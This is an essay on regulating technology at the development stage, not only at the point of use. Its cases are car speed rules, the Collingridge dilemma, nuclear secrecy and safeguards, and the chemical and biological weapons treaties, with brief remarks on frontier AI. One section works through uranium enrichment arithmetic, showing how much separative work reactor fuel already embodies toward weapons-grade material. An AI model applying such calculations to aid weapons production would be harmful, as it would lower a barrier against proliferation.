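# When governments move from regulating the uses of a technology to regulating its development

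## What it means to regulate development instead of use

Technology regulation governs how people make, sell and use technical products. Most of it applies to use. For example, the law punishes a burglar for breaking into a house with a crowbar, but it doesn't punish the company that made the crowbar.

Governments have regulated a few technologies at an earlier stage: in the laboratory, at the supply of raw materials, in the factory or before the first sale. They have tried this with nuclear materials, chemical and biological weapons, medicines, ozone-depleting chemicals, recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different sources), experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and cryptography. Some of those controls have lasted for decades and others collapsed. Legislators now face the choice of whether to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose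 AI models at a given time.

The point of control is the stage at which a legal duty applies. Upstream controls apply before anyone uses the technology, while downstream controls apply to its use or to the harm it causes.

### The stages, with a car as the example

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) sorts legal intervention by its timing: before an act, after the act whether or not harm has followed, and after harm. For a technology, "before the act" is too broad because it covers everything from the first experiment to offering the product for sale. A finer division has seven stages.

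- Research: rules on experiments, or on publishing their results. Cars have almost none. An engineer needs no licence to design a faster engine.
- Inputs: rules on the materials and equipment that the technology needs. Limits on lead in petrol are the nearest example for cars.
- Production: rules on how makers build the thing. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had to carry a system that warns a speeding driver or gently slows the car, under the rule that the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* describes. Since July 2026 new cars also need emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).
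- Possession: rules on who may hold the thing, whether or not they use it. For cars this amounts to little more than registration. A car buyer takes possession after the product's release, but a laboratory may hold a dangerous virus that nobody ever means to release.
- Release: rules that a maker must satisfy before selling or publishing. A European manufacturer presents a dozen or more pre-production cars, and if they pass, a national authority issues a certificate that authorises sale of the model, as EUbusiness' *Car type approval* explains.
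- Use: speed limits, driving licences, bans on drink-driving.
- Liability after harm: the victim of a crash sues the driver. Shavell thinks this works reasonably well for cars, because the victim usually knows who hit him and the driver often has insurance.

A government can often address the same harm at several of these stages. In 1908, people in Britain complained that cars raised dust. That July, a peer reminded the House of Lords that a Royal Commission had named three remedies: altering the structure of the car, treating the roads, or regulating speed (Hansard, 1908).

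In the Commons the same month, Cathcart Wason asked the government to warn manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than 20 miles an hour (Hansard 1908). Another member, Harold Cox, wanted to ban from the highway any car that could exceed 15. The minister, John Burns, refused both. The Royal Commission had considered and rejected a compulsory mechanical limit, and when a third member suggested fitting speed governors, Burns answered that as an engineer he knew how people could tamper with them. He preferred to lower speed limits place by place. He had received applications from 69 local authorities and granted most of them.

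The 2024 European rule gives manufacturers part of the job that Burns left to drivers and councils. It is much weaker than what Wason wanted, because a driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator a little harder.

### What counts as a shift

Regulation shifts from use to development when the law imposes a duty at an earlier stage than before. This happened with car speed in Europe, where manufacturers came under a new duty while the speed limits stayed in force. A shift therefore does not require repealing the rules on use.

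Early restraint can take the form of a law, a funding condition, which binds only those who take the money, or voluntary restraint, which binds nobody. Recombinant DNA research went through all three in under three years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on the research. The US National Institutes of Health then issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance covering all such work within its limits in February 1977. The essay concludes that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient. It bases this on only three histories (nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the lie detector), so the conclusion is better read as a warning than as a general rule.

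Recombinant DNA also shows how controlling a technology early differs from shifting from regulating its use to regulating its development. When Berg's group asked for a halt, the technique had no commercial uses, and governments had no rules on its use to move away from. Nuclear fission was similar. Scientists saw the first sign of it in December 1938. By the following April the German education ministry was banning uranium exports, and that spring the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to stop publishing. Nobody had yet built a reactor or a bomb, and there were no laws on how to use one. Such histories can help explain why an upstream control holds or fails, but not why a government gives up on regulating use, because no government had tried it.

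### Why the law usually waits for use

One reason to wait for harm before penalizing conduct is that harm is evidence of danger, whereas a regulator who acts earlier has to guess which conduct is dangerous. Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. If the state has no idea how likely anyone is to step on it, a penalty for the resulting injury makes more sense than a penalty for leaving the wire there. Waiting also takes less enforcement. Preventing bad driving outright would require a police officer in every car. Most risky behaviour hurts nobody, and Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all of it.

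Another reason is that restrictions also affect innocent users. John Stuart Mill discussed this problem in *On Liberty* (1859), using the example of poisons, which are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. If people bought poison only to commit murder, Mill thought, the state could rightly ban its manufacture. But people also buy it for useful purposes, so restrictions aimed at murderers affect them too. He also worried that the power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some offence easier to commit. As a compromise, he proposed that sellers keep a register of each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would place little burden on honest buyers while creating evidence that could help identify a poisoner.

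*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) expresses much the same concern as the product of two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second measures how well a restriction is targeted. It divides the restriction's effect on misuse by its effect on legitimate use, where each effect is how often the restriction catches that kind of use times how severely it limits it. A product above one means that the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. Early controls tend to be poorly targeted because the person applying them cannot see what anyone will eventually do with the technology.

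The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, traces the freedom of research to a presumption that innovation mostly brings benefits, and notes that some countries write freedom of inquiry into their constitutions. He also finds that research is one of the easier things to control, because governments pay for much of it and can suspend it, and because the researchers are few and know one another. The law's reluctance to restrict research therefore seems to rest more on principle than on practical difficulty. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports the common objection to rules on frontier AI, which is that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone.

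The case for waiting until harm occurs weakens when the threat of punishment no longer deters people. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would manage to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell's later chapter uses an example to show why liability can fail to deter people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off if he doesn't do it. If he is liable only once harm occurs, he faces a 10% chance of losing what he owns, which deters him only if he owns at least 500. A fine he is certain to face for the act itself deters him even if he owns just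 50. The difference between these two amounts grows as the harm gets larger and rarer, which is why Shavell expects safety regulation for nuclear plants, whose owners could never pay for the worst accident.

Anderljung and Hazell would restrict AI capabilities in advance when later measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Regulating early may also be better for innovators than waiting. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that lawsuits are unpredictable because courts make mistakes, and that some firms stay out of a market for fear of being sued. A safety standard set in advance can bring those firms in, especially if meeting it reduces or removes their liability. This is a theoretical model, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

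### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why regulation is hard to time comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and because people acquire a financial interest in keeping things as they are.

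Collingridge's own example, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car in 1908, when changing the design would have been easy but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that runs out. The Commons exchange of that July supports the point about foresight, since members complained about dust and broken road surfaces, and one thought the bicycle was the greater danger. There is less support in it for the idea that the car was easy to control. Burns already regarded a mechanical speed limit as unworkable, and another member assumed that nobody could do away with cars entirely.

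Collingridge thought reliable forecasts were impossible early in a technology's development, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes come to light quickly and can be repaired at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including his advice to keep several technical options open.

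Croy's sharper objection is that the advice requires the foresight Collingridge ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could anticipate air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or decide how much correctability was worth paying for. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also new, but people could forecast its effects much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

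Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and similarly concludes that the dilemma is real, but much more serious in some areas than in others. A new technology often does its damage through familiar pollutants and materials, whose effects regulators can predict: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but their risks come from a limited number of facilities or from standardised designs, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

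Parson finds control hardest when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different activities. He puts artificial intelligence in the last group. These are one scholar's groupings of selected cases, and he concedes that a few decades without disaster may be too short to judge systems that fail very rarely.

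### Seven questions for each case

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends historical comparison as one way to make policy when there is little direct evidence. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The four technologies differed in what resources developers needed, whether there were physical assets to control, and how much people agreed about the risks.

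The historical cases are limited as evidence because in every one of them somebody imposed or attempted an early control. A condition that appears in all of them might appear just as often where a government considered an early control and declined, as Burns did. With that limit in mind, we can use seven questions to identify what the cases have in common.

1. Was there a triggering event? A disaster or a discovery can reveal the harm while the technology is still young enough to change, which eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.
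2. Had rules on use failed? For fission and recombinant DNA the question has no answer, since no such rules existed.
3. Could anyone undo the harm? Damages work only if a court can put a price on the loss and somebody can pay it. Parson adds that letting regulation lag and then catch up is a success only where nature is forgiving enough to avoid sudden collapse.
4. Was there a chokepoint, meaning an input or step that the technology needs, that few parties control and that others can watch? An inspector can count centrifuges more easily than copies of a computer program.
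5. How many developers were there? A handful of firms or laboratories is easier to inspect and to bargain with. A chokepoint tends to keep the number small, so a yes to the previous question and a low number here are partly the same piece of evidence.
6. Did insiders ask for control? Scientists and companies usually understand a risk before officials do, and when they speak up they narrow the information gap that favours waiting. They may also have their own reasons, such as keeping competitors out.
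7. What leverage did the government have? It might own the raw material, pay for the research, buy most of the product or control the border. A government with none of these has to rely on policing private conduct, or on goodwill.

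## Nuclear materials, from wartime secrecy to controls on enrichment and reprocessing

Physicists tried to control nuclear energy before any government did, by limiting what they published. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in England, realised that if an atom struck by one particle gave off two, each of those could strike another atom and the reaction would sustain itself. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late, the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the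 mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

### The attempts to keep fission secret

News that uranium atoms can split reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction now depended on whether each split released enough neutrons, the particles that cause further splits. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

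On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. A letter from Fermi two days later didn't mention secrecy, and weeks passed without a cable. Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

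Szilard's friends tried again with a better plan at the end of March, after German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed, and so did a competing laboratory in Washington. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

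Joliot refused, cabling that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported similar results. The report concerned a harmless side effect of fission, but the French didn't know that. According to Weart, the French also refused because they thought a bomb was many years away, needed to publish first to get money for their work on nuclear power, and believed the scheme came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

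The second attempt, in 1940, worked, although the US government still declined to take part. At a meeting of its uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactor design. Fermi's superior then asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

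In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then begun writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. (Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.) Authors whose papers the committee withheld would get credit later, with the original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

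Breit had two advantages over Szilard. France was falling, so nobody needed to be persuaded that the danger was real. He also went to the journal editors, who were few and handled nearly every important paper, instead of bargaining with each laboratory. But his committee had no authority outside the United States, so it could not have bound the physicists in Paris whose cooperation Szilard had needed.

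### The case against relying on promises

Nuclear bombs are made with enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which also have peaceful uses. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of the element that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most of the rest is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium inside a reactor. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium from used fuel.

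In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including J. Robert Oppenheimer, developed most of the ideas. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

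The argument starts from the fact that producing nuclear material for power and producing it for bombs involve many of the same steps. If nations only promise not to build bombs, each has to trust its neighbours' word. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat as well.

The consultants spent some time trying to make inspection work before they gave up on it as the main safeguard. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people, including scientists and probably students, as well as meters. Few talented people would want a career looking for evidence of bad faith. An agency that only policed would also fall behind technically, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

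So the consultants proposed transferring all the dangerous activities from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all the research on atomic explosives. A country that opened a uranium mine would be in violation whatever its reasons, so nobody would have to guess how it planned to use the uranium, as upstream controls usually require.

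The plan depended on uranium being a chokepoint. The consultants were confident that nobody could make atomic explosives without it, and they understood that rich deposits occurred in only a few places. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some writers now treat advanced AI chips as a comparable chokepoint. The plan would have left nations in control of radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with another isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that the Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power. The Authority would spread these plants among countries so that no nation could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

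Two of the plan's technical assumptions did not hold up. Other scientists criticized its reliance on denaturing soon after it became public, and later experience has supported them, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. By the 1950s prospectors had also found far more uranium than anyone expected, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, concludes that owning all the mines was no longer workable. The consultants had at least warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move.

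### The failure of the Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his revised plan, violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and private industry would keep much of the mining and refining. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up almost nothing.

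Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative, which reversed the American order by putting disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in effect ended it.

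Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. The two countries mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Policymakers were also badly informed. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although critics at the time pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote.

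Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Even so, it is a useful test of the seven conditions. There had been a shocking triggering event, there was a plausible chokepoint, very few countries could build a bomb, and the scientists themselves were campaigning for control. These conditions were enough for the United States to adopt a radical plan as official policy, but not for the Soviet Union to accept it. Neither government had enough leverage over the other.

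### Monopoly and secrecy at home

The US government could control nuclear development within its own borders because it had paid for the bomb and owned the plants. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the materials and plants to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors but could not own fissionable material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium.

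The secrecy rules were just as broad. They covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission had declassified it. If a physicist working on her own discovered something new in these areas, her idea would have been secret as soon as she thought of it. No other American law had restricted peacetime research so much.

The secrecy failed in its main purpose. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, point out that Soviet spies had penetrated the secrecy during the war, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that a bomb could work. They call secrecy a waning asset because countries industrialise and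 knowledge spreads.

### Sharing the technology in return for promises

In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course with his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which said the United States would share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. Congress then rewrote the law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and operate reactors under licence, and allowed the government to sign cooperation agreements with other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes Atoms for Peace as partly an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and to draw attention away from its military side.

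The IAEA was much weaker than the Authority proposed in the 1946 plan. It owned no mines or enrichment plants. Its inspectors checked that countries used particular reactors and materials for peaceful purposes, usually because the supplier had made this a condition of the sale. Governments had moved control from production back to use, and were relying on the combination of promises and inspectors that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected.

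The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, made the arrangement more systematic by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, wherever it came from. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the treaty now has 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal other members dispute.

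Safeguards work much like an audit. A plant's operator declares what nuclear material it holds, what came in and what went out. Inspectors compare those records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb being made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The figures allow for losses in manufacture. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

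The audit works well for a small reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel rods. It is less reliable at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is dissolved in acid and moving through pipes. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add other checks, but they can't remove the uncertainty by counting more carefully.

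### India's test and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised both countries to use it only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not inspect the reactor, because the deal was older than the agency. India had built its own reprocessing plant and had not joined the NPT. Its government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promises.

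Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where peaceful use ends, and that governments settle the boundary by negotiation because the technology itself doesn't determine it.

By 1974, nuclear technology had rules on use, which it had lacked in 1939, but one of them had just publicly failed. The governments that sold nuclear equipment responded by tightening control over what they sold. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, list items that members should export only under safeguards and call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to anyone. The suppliers had to act together because a buyer who disliked one seller's conditions could otherwise go to another.

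The United States went further with its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including plants it had built itself, before it could buy American reactors or fuel. It also needed American consent to reprocess the fuel, and would lose its supplies if it tested a bomb. President Carter had already halted commercial reprocessing at home in 1977. President Reagan lifted the halt in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not resume.

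### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

An enrichment plant splits a stream of uranium into a richer product and poorer leftovers, called tails. The effort this takes depends on the share of uranium-235 in each, and engineers measure it in separative work units (SWU). To make an amount P of product, the plant needs an amount F of feed and leaves an amount T of tails:

F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P

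Here x_P, x_T and x_F are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. The work is then:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90%, a typical level for weapons, is 27.8 kg of uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Producing it from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), with 0.3% left in the tails, takes about 6,060 kg of feed and 5,360 separative work units (SWU).

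Now divide the job into two steps. The first is to make ordinary power-station fuel, enriched to 4.5%. The country needs 593 kg of it, at 6.23 SWU per kg, which comes to about 3,700 SWU. Taking this fuel the rest of the way to 90% costs only another 1,660. So 69% of the work is already done when the uranium is still reactor fuel. The same calculation for other levels gives:

| Enrichment | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Share of the work already done |
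|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% |
| 4.5% (power-station fuel) | 593 kg | 69% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 126 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| 90% (weapons) | 27.8 kg | 100% |

This is because enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, while power-station fuel has only 21.

A country in a hurry could reduce the enrichment work further by using more fuel. If it started with 978 kg of the same fuel and discarded tails of 2%, the final step would take about 880 SWU instead of 1,660. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 125,000 SWU to enrich. The plant that supplies one such reactor could instead produce about 23 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium each year.

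The problem with denaturing is also clear from these numbers. Power-station fuel is denatured uranium in the 1946 sense, because nobody can make a bomb from it as it stands. But anyone with an enrichment plant can undo the denaturing with less than a third of the total work. Denaturing failed more completely for plutonium, and the IAEA applies its 8 kg figure to almost every isotopic mixture. The suppliers therefore concentrated on enrichment and reprocessing plants, since a country that has one can be very close to a bomb without having broken any promise.

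### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors to whom the Security Council had given much wider powers discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. The consultants of 1946 had worried about factories using principles unknown to inspectors. Iraq used a well-known principle, but the pre-war inspectors had no mandate to look for undeclared plants.

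The Security Council had Iraq's nuclear weapons programme dismantled, and governments then tightened export rules. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to make major sales conditional on safeguards covering all of the buyer's nuclear activities, and to control exports of dual-use goods such as specialised machine tools.

The second change was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it has to declare its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at short notice, in some cases two hours, and take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol requires countries to report on almost every stage from research to use, but it does not restrict the work itself. Adoption is voluntary, and more than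 140 countries have adopted it. Iran applied it from 2016 until February 2021, by which time it was enriching uranium to 20%, and began enriching to 60% two months later.

The system has done well by one measure, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy feared in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by the end of 1964. Nine have it today, and only three of those acquired it after the NPT came into force, according to a note that AI Safety Fundamentals added to Rosenthal and Stern's account. South Africa built weapons and later gave them up. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the controls. Many countries that could build a bomb have less reason to want one because an American alliance protects them, and sanctions have probably deterred others. Force has also played a part, as when Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. The controls probably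 matter most for countries that want a bomb but can't make the equipment themselves.

### The missing treaty on production

None of these rules stops the nuclear powers from making more material for their own weapons. A treaty to end that production has been on the agenda since 1993, when the UN General Assembly called for one. In 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon got the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, to agree on a mandate for talks. He did so by leaving open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks.

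That question has held it up ever since. A ban on new production alone would have little effect on the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which have large stocks left over from the Cold War and have already declared that they no longer produce material for weapons. Pakistan's stock is smaller than the one its rival India could draw on, and Pakistan argues that such a ban would make the gap permanent. It also objects to a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the requirement for full safeguards. India can now import uranium for its power stations, which frees its own uranium for weapons. The Conference works by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block the start of negotiations since 2009.

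The Soviet Union had made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries tend to raise this objection to production controls because the controls favour whoever has already produced the most. Extending the controls to existing stocks would answer the objection, but the countries with the biggest stocks would have to agree, and inspectors would have to verify decades of secret production.

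Supporters of a fissile material cut-off treaty have continued the preparatory work. A working paper for the 2026 NPT review, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes three decades of effort on definitions and scope, and ministers from supporting countries met in September 2025 (United Nations, *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). But the politics have worsened. The NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* attributes this to disagreement over Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously.

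Negotiations on the production treaty have still not begun, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*. Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026) reported. The presidency rotates every few weeks and carries little power, and Pakistan can block the talks whether or not it holds the post.

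## Chemical and biological weapons, from a ban on use to a ban on making them

The Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan is blocking the fissile material talks, has agreed on a production ban before. In 1992 its members finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and twenty years earlier a predecessor body had finished the Biological Weapons Convention. The two treaties ban developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Before them, the main international rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which only banned using the weapons in war.

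### How a plan to stop exports became a ban on use

The Protocol began as an upstream control, a proposed ban on exporting poison gas. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed it in May 1925, when governments met in Geneva to write a treaty on the arms trade. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that Burton himself pointed out two difficulties. Governments would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and countries with no chemical industry would be unable to arm themselves with gas while the others could make as much as they liked.

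The second difficulty defeated the plan for an export ban. An Italian general, Alberto de Marinis, argued that such a ban would give the producing countries an unfair advantage unless everyone first gave up using gas, and nearly all the delegates agreed. Pakistan now makes much the same complaint about fissile material. The conference had no mandate to ban production, so it settled for a ban on use, borrowing the wording of a 1922 treaty that had never come into force. Poland had germ weapons added to the text. Its delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, warned that they were easier and cheaper to make than gas, and that a country could make them in complete secrecy.

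In 1920 a commission of military officers had already advised the League of Nations that limits on peacetime production would not prevent the use of gas in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. The British politician Lord Robert Cecil then suggested that scientists publish their discoveries about poison gas, so that no country could gain from a secret. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to persuade scientists to do this. Szilard later tried the opposite approach with fission, asking physicists to keep their results secret.

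The Geneva Protocol bound members only towards one another, and if one member used gas, its victim could retaliate in kind. Many governments stated this in reservations when they joined. According to NTI, France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would not bind it towards an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains that these reservations turned the treaty into a promise not to use the banned weapons first. The major powers still had a reason to produce gas, because they could not retaliate in kind without it.

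The Protocol's early record was mixed. Italy had joined but still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. The main European armies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation may explain this just as well as the treaty does. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first, even though the Senate had never voted on the treaty. The United States joined in 1975.

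### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The League of Nations' experts had similarly doubted in 1924 that an army could confine the spread of plague or cholera.

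These doubts don't fully explain Nixon's decision. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, points out that secret field trials had shown germ weapons could kill on a massive scale. The reviewer suspects that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons, and that Nixon wanted to convince those countries it wasn't worth the effort. Criticism of the American use of herbicides in Vietnam probably also influenced him.

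Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons first, because a chemical ban looked much harder to agree on. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban doesn't mention research, and governments later addressed risky civilian work on pathogens mostly through funding rules.

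This treaty did not follow a recent attack. Governments said they didn't need the weapons they were giving up, so they agreed to it fairly easily and saw little reason to press for inspections. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection, and the United States did not insist on it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

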